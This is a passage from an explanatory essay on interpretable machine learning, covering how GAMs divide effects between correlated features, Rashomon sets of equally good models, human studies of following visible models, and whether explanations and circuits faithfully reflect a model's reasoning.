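$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) = \big(f_1(x) + u(x)\big) + \big(f_2(x) - u(x)\big)$$

so anyone could add u to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing a single prediction. If a heavy patient should get 2 points in total, the two columns could contribute 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. In the last version, a reader would think that one record of a high weight is very dangerous and the other protects the patient.

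The data don't show which version is right, so the result depends on the training method. A penalty on the squares of the points favors 1 and 1, since 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² + 0² = 4. A penalty on the number of features favors 2 and 0. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of GAM in the heart attack study, improves its curves one feature at a time in a fixed rotation, which tends to divide the effect between similar columns. A method that improves the most useful feature at each step tends to give nearly all of the effect to one column.

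Columns are rarely identical, but age, number of diseases and nursing home residence are all correlated. With such features, one way of dividing the effect among them fits the data better than another, though often only slightly.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of training a GAM on ten datasets. The average AUCs of four of the best were within about 0.002 of one another, but the feature curves they learned could differ greatly.

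Three methods gave different effects for race and length of stay when fitted to the same data, which had six features for 6,172 defendants from Broward County. A GAM made of smooth curves (splines) showed a strong effect of race and a steep increase in risk with length of stay. A sparse version of the EBM, which updates the most useful feature at each step, showed almost no effect of race. FLAM, which penalizes every change in a curve's height, showed no effect of length of stay. Their AUCs were 0.743, 0.745 and 0.742, and these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 0.01 for each method.

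Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can show no effect for race and still pick up the same pattern through features correlated with it, such as zip code. A reader who saw only that model might conclude that race made no difference. Chang and colleagues prefer GAMs that spread effects over many features, since these at least make a possible bias visible. This conflicts with the usual preference for sparsity.

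They also argue that sparse GAMs predict worse for small groups. On census data from 32,561 people, the sparse EBM's overall loss was 5.3% higher than the ordinary EBM's, but its loss was 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was listed as "Other." Among the defendants, its loss was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian people and 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans. Groups that small can't support a firm conclusion, and the increase was close to the average for the larger racial groups in the census data.

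In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) used the same census data and tuned an EBM's training settings to predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUC stayed near 0.93. They take this as a sign that the model relied less on sex. But the data also list people as husbands or wives, so another column could have taken over part of the effect. Comparing the predictions for men and women would be a better check than the feature ranking.

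### A dip at 332

A strange bump in a curve may come from a fault in the data, a real effect or the algorithm. Chang and colleagues found examples of each in models that predicted deaths in intensive care.

One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve had a sharp dip in risk at exactly 332. Doctors often do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Many low-risk patients therefore had the same false value. A spline can't bend sharply enough to show the dip, so the smooth GAM spread it over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose ratio really was in that range.

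The EBM's predicted risk also dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds, which would make the dips a milder version of the asthma problem.

However, another of their tests casts some doubt on this. They kept the patients' real features but generated artificial outcomes from smooth curves, so they knew the true curves. GAMs built from trees, including the EBM, still produced a sudden jump at 225 and a drop at 175, although the true curve had neither. In general, each method was best at recovering the kind of curve it produces itself.

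Chang and colleagues still recommend GAMs built from trees, mainly because smooth ones can hide problems like the dip at 332. An analyst who finds a suspicious jump can train several kinds of GAM to see whether it recurs, but a jump can be in the data even if some of them don't show it, as when the smooth GAM missed the dip. It is more reliable to look up the patients at that value and find out how their records were produced.

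### What a repair changes elsewhere

Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They adjust every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

Deleting a term that averages zero across patients can still change every patient's score. If the 10% of patients with asthma get −0.45 points from an asthma term, the others must get +0.05 for the average to be zero. Deleting the term raises the asthma patients' scores by 0.45 and lowers everyone else's by 0.05.

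Overlapping features make the result of an edit much harder to foresee. Return to the patient whose weight appears in two columns, A and B, and suppose that everything else about the patient gives a 10% risk of death. The points are log-odds, so 2 points raise the risk to about 45%. An editor who distrusts column B deletes its curve:

| Points from A | Points from B | Risk before | Risk after deleting B |
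|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | −3 | 45% | 94% |

The three models made identical predictions before the edit. The effect of the deletion depends entirely on how the training method happened to divide the points.

Retraining without the deleted column avoids this, but it can bring the original fault back. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining curves change when someone removes a feature and retrains the model. Their data also have columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a model without the asthma column might give patients with those conditions a lower risk instead. An expert would have to read all the curves again after each repair.

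Rules in a list depend on one another even more directly. In the three-rule list for predicting arrest, the first rule covers all men aged 18 to 20. If a court deleted it as unfair to young men, those with more than three prior offenses would reach the third rule, which would still predict arrest. But the third rule's accuracy in training was measured without them, so that figure would no longer apply.

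When the fault lies in the data, no test on those data can confirm that a repair is right. Setting the asthma term to zero is safer than leaving it negative, but zero still understates the risk for untreated patients, and any value an expert chooses instead is a judgment.

### Searching the good models for an acceptable one

If many models predict about equally well, an expert who objects to one may find another that already meets the objection, so the first doesn't always need editing. Rudin and colleagues want algorithms to return all of these models, known as the Rashomon set, so that experts can search the set themselves instead of asking for a new model each time they find a flaw.

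For decision trees, an algorithm called TreeFARMS lists every tree whose total is close to the best. A program can then filter the list for trees that meet a new requirement, such as a limit on the difference between two groups. Another tool, TimberTrek, lets people browse the trees. In one example, it shows the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data. Finding the whole set takes much more computation than finding one tree, but according to Rudin and colleagues it takes only minutes for most problems of reasonable size.

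GAMs have continuous weights, so no program can list all the good ones. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the set by its shape. They cut each feature into ranges and give each range a weight. Once the ranges are fixed, the good models form a single region without holes or dents, and the program fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside it:

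$$(\omega - \omega_c)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

Here ω is the list of weights, ω_c is the center of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q sets its width in each direction. With two weights, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. If the two columns are nearly identical, the ellipse is long and thin, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the predictions. If the sum of the weights has to stay between 1.9 and 2.1 but their difference can be anything from −3 to 3, each weight can range from about −0.5 to 2.5. An expert who thinks neither column should lower the risk can choose a model in which both weights are positive.

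The ellipsoid makes several checks fast. If an expert wants risk never to fall as age rises, a solver searches the weights that meet this condition for those that minimize the left-hand side of the ellipsoid's inequality. If the minimum is at most 1, the model is in the set. When a user redraws a curve and the edited model falls outside the set, the program can find a nearby model inside it, though this may change other curves too. The user can also sample many models from the set to see whether a sudden jump appears in most of them. Zhong and colleagues report that the ellipsoid includes few models outside the true set and covers most, but not all, of those in it, so a failed search doesn't quite prove that no acceptable model exists.

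These algorithms are designed for tabular data. A similar search might work for a prototype network if the underlying image network stayed fixed, because the last step is again a weighted sum. An expert could then look for weights that keep the model accurate while ignoring a bad prototype, such as one showing the colored patches next to benign skin lesions. But the search could not create a good prototype if the network had none.

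The Rashomon set is also least helpful when the recorded outcomes are misleading, because those outcomes determine which models count as good. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, 6% of those with asthma die with treatment, and an expert wants the model to give them a risk of 15%. That change would raise the average logarithmic loss over all patients by about 0.004, or by 0.0004 if only 1% had asthma. If the set includes models with a loss within 0.002 of the lowest, it could contain the corrected model when 1% of patients have asthma, but probably not when 10% do. So the more patients a fault affects, the less likely the set is to contain a model without it.

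When there are many good models, an expert can also more easily find one that confirms what they already believe. An expert who wants a rearrest model with no visible effect of race can probably find one among the GAMs that Chang and colleagues compared, and it would be as accurate as the others. The expert's approval would then be little evidence of whether the model treats defendants differently by race.

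## Do people catch more errors when they can follow the model?

A short model has fewer entries for people to mistype, but most experiments suggest that seeing how it works doesn't help them notice more of its mistakes. In the most careful experiments, people who saw a model's formula often corrected a large mistake less than people who didn't see it, although a short warning removed the difference.

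### Fewer entries, fewer typing errors

If people mistype 1% of entries, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a form with k entries contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

COMPAS can be compared with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published score that some US judges see before they decide on bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the PSA uses nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates.

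| Model | Entries | Forms with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule arrest list | 3 | 3% |
| A five-item score | 5 | 5% |
| PSA | 9 | 9% |
| COMPAS | 130 | 73% |

The 1% is Rudin's assumption, not a measured rate. If the errors cluster in a few carelessly completed forms, fewer forms will contain an error than if they were spread evenly. But Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and sometimes determine who gets bail. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Wexler to support the claim that such errors may have kept people in prison for extra years. Two people with identical histories could get different decisions because a clerk made a typing error on one form.

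Each entry counts for more in a short model, so a single error is more likely to change the result. But the five-entry form has 0.05 errors on average, while the 130-entry form has 1.3, or 26 times as many. The short form would lose its advantage only if an error on it were about 26 times as likely to change the decision as an error on the long form.

A short form is also easier to check. For example, a nurse can see that an 81-year-old has been scored as 18. A defendant who gets a copy of all 130 answers can find a wrong one too, but can't show that it affected the score while the formula is secret.

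### Pricing an apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people notice when a model is badly wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed dollar amount and adds up the results.

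The first experiment had 1,250 participants, randomly divided into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the dollar amounts either visible or hidden. The two models gave the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so almost the only difference between these four groups was what they could see of the model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

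After practicing on ten apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, though everyone would have done better to copy it. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't, regardless of how many features the formula had. The average estimate with the two-feature formula was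 $1.48 million.

The result was less clear for another unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula priced it less accurately than those with a black box, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. People with no model priced it most accurately.

The researchers had expected a visible formula to help. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people, dividing the prices by ten to match typical US prices, and got nearly the same results.

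In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the disadvantage disappeared. This time, participants priced all twelve apartments by themselves before seeing the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

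Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.4, because they moved 40% of the way to the prediction. People again followed the two-feature formula no more than they followed the eight-feature black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the order mattered. A screen full of numbers may distract people from an apartment's oddities, but people who have already priced the apartment have had to look at it. In the earlier experiments, people also had their own guess of the model's prediction in front of them when they set a price. Those who saw the two-feature formula had guessed the inflated price quite accurately and may have stayed near it. Those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

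The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, so the guesses can't fully explain this effect. People corrected more when they saw the warning, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference.

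The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee regardless of performance, and the sessions were short. A doctor or a judge might be more careful. Still, people who saw the formula could read that a third bathroom in a tiny apartment added $350,000, and they did worse than those who couldn't see it. The remedy, flagging unusual inputs, doesn't require an interpretable model either, since a program can do it just as easily for a black box.

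### Data scientists and planted faults

Professionals also miss faults that a readable model displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP displays. The researchers had planted or selected six problems and asked a question about each. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the predictions jumped at 38. This is the same kind of fault as the false lung measurements of 332 that showed up in a GAM's curve.

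| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to guide improvements | 8 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| Two columns for education | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 |

Most participants noticed two of the problems, which they could spot from general experience. The other four required a close look at the displays or the data, and participants noticed them only 11 out of 44 possible times. Yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

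Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. GAM users read the displays more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less taxing. But no more than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on any of the displays meant, and about half didn't understand them at all. The researchers had rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, especially if they used the GAM, but rated it about as ready for deployment. Participants with more machine learning experience read the displays better and were less willing to deploy the model.

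The study had no group without displays, so it can't show whether the displays made people careless. But it shows that most readers can miss a fault that is visible in a curve. The team that found the false value of 332 specialized in such models and was looking for odd shapes.

### Doctors and judges

Wrong advice from a computer strongly influences doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made the later errors more persuasive.

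Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from such errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and found only six that explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had misclassified. Two of the six found that explanations made doctors safer, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent blind agreement, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

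*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The biased advice alone may have caused the drop, but the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognize the bias. Expertise may offer some protection. In a dermatology experiment described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did.

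Most of this research concerns explanations added to black boxes, which Rudin doesn't trust either. Bail courts offer a closer test of an interpretable model because the PSA's formula is public. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA in some cases, chosen essentially at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone. *Triage Score* (2026) makes the same comparison with data from a trial in Utah.

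These comparisons can measure whether the score improves decisions, but not whether it matters that judges understand the score. Testing that would require another group of judges who saw the same score without knowing how it was calculated, as in the apartment experiments.

### Trust and the decision to trust

People followed the visible apartment model no more closely than the hidden one. This doesn't count against Rudin and colleagues, who claimed that interpretable models would give people much more information for deciding whether to trust the models, not that people would follow them more closely.

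People's failure to correct mistakes counts against interpretable models, at least for users like those in the experiments. If seeing the formula helps people decide when to trust a model, those who see it should depart from the model's predictions more when they are badly wrong. In three of the four experiments, they departed from them less than people who couldn't see the formula, unless a warning drew their attention to the problem.

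However, the apartment experiments tested only how people decide whether to accept each prediction. A hospital also makes a one-time decision about whether to adopt a model, and it can take weeks and call in specialists, as the pneumonia researchers did when they found the asthma pattern. In a study by Kaur and colleagues that came closer to testing this kind of decision, most data scientists were willing to deploy a model with planted faults, but those who read the displays well were more reluctant. The case for interpretable models is therefore stronger when an expert reviews the model before use than when a busy person glances at it for each patient.

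The third apartment experiment also suggests a cheap precaution for individual predictions. Doctors could write down their own estimate before they see the score.

### Is a good clinical trial enough?

Critics of the demand for interpretability argue that a model, like a drug, should be judged by how well it works in tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments either. A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

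If the black box is more accurate, choosing the readable model can cost lives. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that some authors call the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice." Whether it is one depends on how many mistakes doctors catch. Suppose a model is wrong for a share e of patients, and doctors correct a share c of its wrong predictions but mistakenly overrule a share s of its right ones. The final error rate is

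$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose the black box is wrong for 8% of patients, the readable model is wrong for 10%, and doctors wrongly change 1% of the correct predictions from either model (s = 1%). If doctors correct 10% of the black box's mistakes, the final error rate is 8.1%. They would have to correct about 28% of the readable model's mistakes to reach the same rate. Nothing in the experiments so far suggests such a large improvement. But if the two models are equally accurate, as they often are on noisy tabular data, this argument is no reason to choose the black box.

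Babic, Gerke and colleagues applied the argument to regulation in a 2021 article in *Science*. They want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials of how a device performs with its intended users, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether someone can explain it. They mainly criticize post hoc explanations, which they think give doctors a false sense of understanding. They accept interpretable models for some purposes, such as deciding which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. In that case, they would give up some accuracy for a procedure that everyone can inspect. This argument is based on fairness, so it holds even if people don't catch more errors.

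*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge of prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. A more accurate model doesn't help patients if their doctors refuse to use it.

The tests are also often missing or misleading. Babic and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices, usually without a clinical trial, because they were similar to a device already on the market. Rudin and colleagues describe a model for in vitro fertilization whose reported AUC was inflated because the sample contained many obvious cases. Suppose 80% of the embryos that fail are plainly unfit, and the model always ranks them below the successful ones. If it ranks the other 20% at random, its AUC is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, although it is useless for the hard choices.

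Even a sound trial covers only the conditions it tested. Suppose the hospital with the ward score starts admitting everyone through the emergency department. Every patient then gets the point for emergency admission, so more of them reach the threshold of 5. Anyone who reads the score can predict the extra calls. A hospital can also track a black box's errors after such a change, but only once it knows the outcomes, which takes five years for a prediction of five-year survival.

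Users may also have information that the model leaves out. Wisconsin law requires bail judges to consider a defendant's ties to the community, which are not among the PSA's nine factors. A judge who knows the formula can take those ties into account without counting anything twice. Rudin argues that it is very hard to work out how much such a fact should raise or lower the risk when the model is a black box.

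The ward score makes this kind of adjustment easy. The 81-year-old woman had 6 points, 3 of them for rapid breathing. A nurse who knows the woman has just climbed a flight of stairs can subtract those 3 points and measure her breathing again in ten minutes. If a black box had put the woman's risk at 70%, the nurse wouldn't know how much of that came from her breathing.

In the apartment experiments, people with the two-feature formula could see that it ignored the number of bedrooms, but most of the time they corrected it less. Nurses know far more about breathing than most people know about Manhattan real estate, but that doesn't guarantee better corrections. A hospital could test whether seeing the full score helps by giving it to some wards and only the total to others, then comparing how many patients each group missed. The trial would count every mistake the nurses caught or added, but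 not mistakes that appear only after conditions change.

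## What counts as a model's actual reasoning?

When a model is a short scoring system, the steps that produce a prediction also explain it. For larger models, researchers disagree about whether an explanation must match the model's internal steps or only its behavior, and how closely. Some also doubt that a neural network has a single set of steps that anyone could write down.

Rudin takes the strictest view, that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its reader can't tell which cases those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. A nurse who adds 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 on the ward score repeats the model's calculation.

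This argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement can be true however complicated the model is. If a bank reruns its model on a rejected application with the monthly income raised by €200, and the application passes, then the extra €200 would have changed the decision. But Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out too much to be useful. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same pixels of the same photograph. The maps show which pixels affect the network's output, but not how the network uses them.

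### A stand-in that uses race

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model depended on race as well as on age and criminal history, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

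An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else, and has no information about race. In the data, members of group A are either 20 or 40 years old, and members of group B are all 30. A linear formula can then reproduce every score:

$$\text{score} = 11 - 0.3 \times \text{age} + 3 \;\text{ (only for group A)}$$

| Group | Age | Tool | Linear formula |
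|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 11 − 6 + 3 = 8 |
| A | 40 | 2 | 11 − 12 + 3 = 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 11 − 9 = 2 |

A straight line can't follow the sudden drop at 25, so the formula uses group membership to make up the difference. A reader would wrongly conclude that the tool adds 3 points for belonging to group A. Testing more people like these would not reveal the mistake, but testing a 30-year-old from group A would, because the tool gives that person 2 points and the formula gives 5. Real data usually include people of many ages in every group, so the stand-in would match less closely, but a smaller version of the error can remain.

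Even if COMPAS does not use race, it could still give one racial group higher scores through age and criminal history. The remedy would then be different, because there would be no race term to delete. Rudin suggests calling models that approximate another model's predictions "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### A readable last step on an unreadable network

Rudin's claim that an interpretable model's explanation is its computation holds fully only if a person can follow every step. In prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, people can follow only the last step, and the scores used in that step may not measure what they appear to.

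Some new models for tabular data have the same problem. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe a method called TICL³. It starts from a tabular foundation model, TabICLv2, which predicts the outcome of every training case and also describes each case by a list of internal coordinates. TICL³ fits one linear model to those predictions. For each new case, it then finds the 400 training cases with the most similar coordinates and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on them. The sum of the two is a formula made for that one case:

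$$\text{score} = \text{baseline} + w_1(z_1 - \bar{z}_1) + \dots + w_p(z_p - \bar{z}_p)$$

Here z is the case's value for a feature, z̄ is the average value, and w is the combined weight. The contributions add up exactly to the score. On four collections of datasets, TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 and 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate than the explainable boosting machine.

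Eisenberg and colleagues state that the formula doesn't show how a feature affected which similar cases were chosen or how the weights were fitted. If blood pressure has a weight of zero, it may still have affected the prediction, because a different blood pressure could have led to a different set of 400 patients and so to different weights for the other features.

The gap is obvious in a faster variant, which fits 64 formulas in advance and blends the ones closest to the new case. For 43.8% of cases from real datasets, every weight in the blended formula for the predicted class was zero, which would mean that no feature mattered. But the predictions varied from case to case, because the network's coordinates determined which formulas went into the blend. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore don't treat this variant as an equally good source of explanations.

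Rudin could accept much of this, because she has described a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. But if a model with a readable last step belongs on that spectrum, interpretable models and explained black boxes differ partly in degree.

### Arithmetic, algorithm or reasons

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "computation," which can mean a model's arithmetic or its algorithm. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can list every multiplication behind a prediction, and the list would be perfectly faithful but too long to be useful. An algorithm describes the same process in fewer, larger steps, such as "add up the warning signs and call a doctor at five points." Many people who ask for a model's reasoning instead want reasons they would recognize, such as that fast breathing can be a sign of serious illness.

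In the ward score, all of these are nearly the same, because the arithmetic is short enough to serve as the algorithm and each item corresponds to a reason a nurse would accept. But they can differ even in a readable model. The pneumonia GAM did subtract points for asthma, although asthma itself does not protect patients. Rudin accepts this limit and uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

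Confusing a model's reasoning with the process that produced the labels can make a method look more faithful than it is. Eisenberg and colleagues built four artificial tasks in which they knew which features had produced the labels, then checked whether different methods ranked those features highly. The post hoc methods they applied to TabICLv2 all did better than TICL³'s own weights on every task. LIME's average F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.54 for TICL³, even though LIME only approximates TabICLv2's behavior and TICL³'s weights account exactly for that model's score. But this doesn't show that LIME described TabICLv2 correctly, since the network may have relied on other features that were correlated with the labels.

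### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of as all or nothing. They thought perfect faithfulness was probably out of reach, so it was more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. They also distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and wanted models described as inherently interpretable to pass the same tests as post hoc methods.

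Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose one such test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer turn each explanation into one curve per feature, read each curve at the values of a new case, and add the readings:

$$g(x) = \text{constant} + c_1(x_1) + \dots + c_p(x_p)$$

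They fit only the constant, so a good match can't come from the flexibility of a second model. They then compare g with the black box on cases they did not give the explanation method, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to the same value for everyone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the small changes in prediction as a feature moves through narrow ranges. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so they averaged these numbers within up to 20 ranges of each feature to get a curve. The table shows the averages for four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets. Its last column covers only the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

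| Source of the curves | Match with the black box (R²) | Match after shuffling the curves (R²) | AUC for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.845 |

Shuffling assigns each curve's heights to the wrong feature values. The scores fell below zero after shuffling, so the test responds to what the explanation contains.

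Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the features are independent, no sum of single-feature curves summarizes the model better than the sum of its PDP curves. Whatever that sum misses then comes from interactions. In the earlier two-drug example, patients recover if they took exactly one drug. On average, neither drug makes a difference, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt model predicts a 50% chance of recovery for everyone. Its R² is 0, although a tree with four leaves would describe the model perfectly.

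Selbæk and Hammer apply their results to Rudin's argument. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM with smooth curves and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because it keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations convey almost as much as the GAM would. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which is also about people's ability to contest decisions.

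These figures support Rudin at least as well, because the black box's advantage over the GAM comes from interactions, which the curves leave out. A hospital that chose the black box for its additional 0.017 of AUC would get no account of the interactions that produced it.

The test also measures a model's behavior rather than its internal steps. The formula that adds 3 points for group A would get a perfect score as long as the new cases resembled the old ones. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black box's predictions within ranges of each feature and used those averages as curves, without any explanation method. When they fitted a weight to each curve, the control scored 0.78, and SHAP scored 0.82. This suggests that most of the score requires only knowing how the predictions rise and fall along each feature, which is what Rudin means by a summary of predictions.

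Correlated features are another problem. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unweighted lowers R² by 1% to 2% for typical tables. But on their real datasets, fitting weights raised the PDP score from 0.70 to 0.81. Under their theory, a gain this large suggests that correlation distorts the curves considerably.

Other ways of grading explanations can be much worse. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations and checked how often six measures scored the originals higher. The best measure, faithfulness correlation, changes groups of features and checks whether the output moves as the explanation predicts. It scored the original higher 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the rebuilding test. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few features scored the original higher only about a third of the time. Sparsity is therefore not evidence that an explanation is true,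 though it may make the explanation easier to read.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a network uses, not just one that matches its predictions. They test a proposed algorithm by changing the network's internal values. They call the part of the network that carries out a behavior a circuit.

Suppose a network has learned the two-drug rule, and a researcher thinks certain neurons record whether the patient took at least one drug. The researcher runs the network on a patient who took neither, but gives those neurons the values they have for a patient who took only drug a. If the hypothesis is right, and another part of the network still records that the patient didn't take both, the prediction should change from "no recovery" to "recovery." An algorithm that predicts the result of every such swap is causally aligned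 with the network. The race formula would fail this kind of test, because the tool has no internal value for race that the researcher could swap.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network on the two-drug rule, which logicians call XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to place them in the network. They found 159, and both algorithms passed every swap.

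Such algorithms can take different steps even though they always give the same answers. One might check that the patient took at least one drug and then that the patient did not take both. Another might look separately for "a without b" and "b without a." A patient who asked how the network had decided could get either account, and both could pass every test.

Méloux and colleagues found a median of 910,000 circuit interpretations for networks with five neurons per hidden layer, compared with 38 for networks with two. Favoring simpler explanations didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Larger networks trained on many tasks could therefore be less ambiguous, but the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten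 zeros from ones.

According to Méloux and colleagues, several explanations of a network may serve equally well if the goal is to predict or control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but predict the same motions. For people who want to know what actually happened inside the network, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

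### Different circuits in language models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a more reassuring answer. They studied how five language models copy a word that appeared earlier in a sequence, and extracted 75 circuits using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally also worked for common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections found with most of the word sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search for a circuit picks one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. As a check, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

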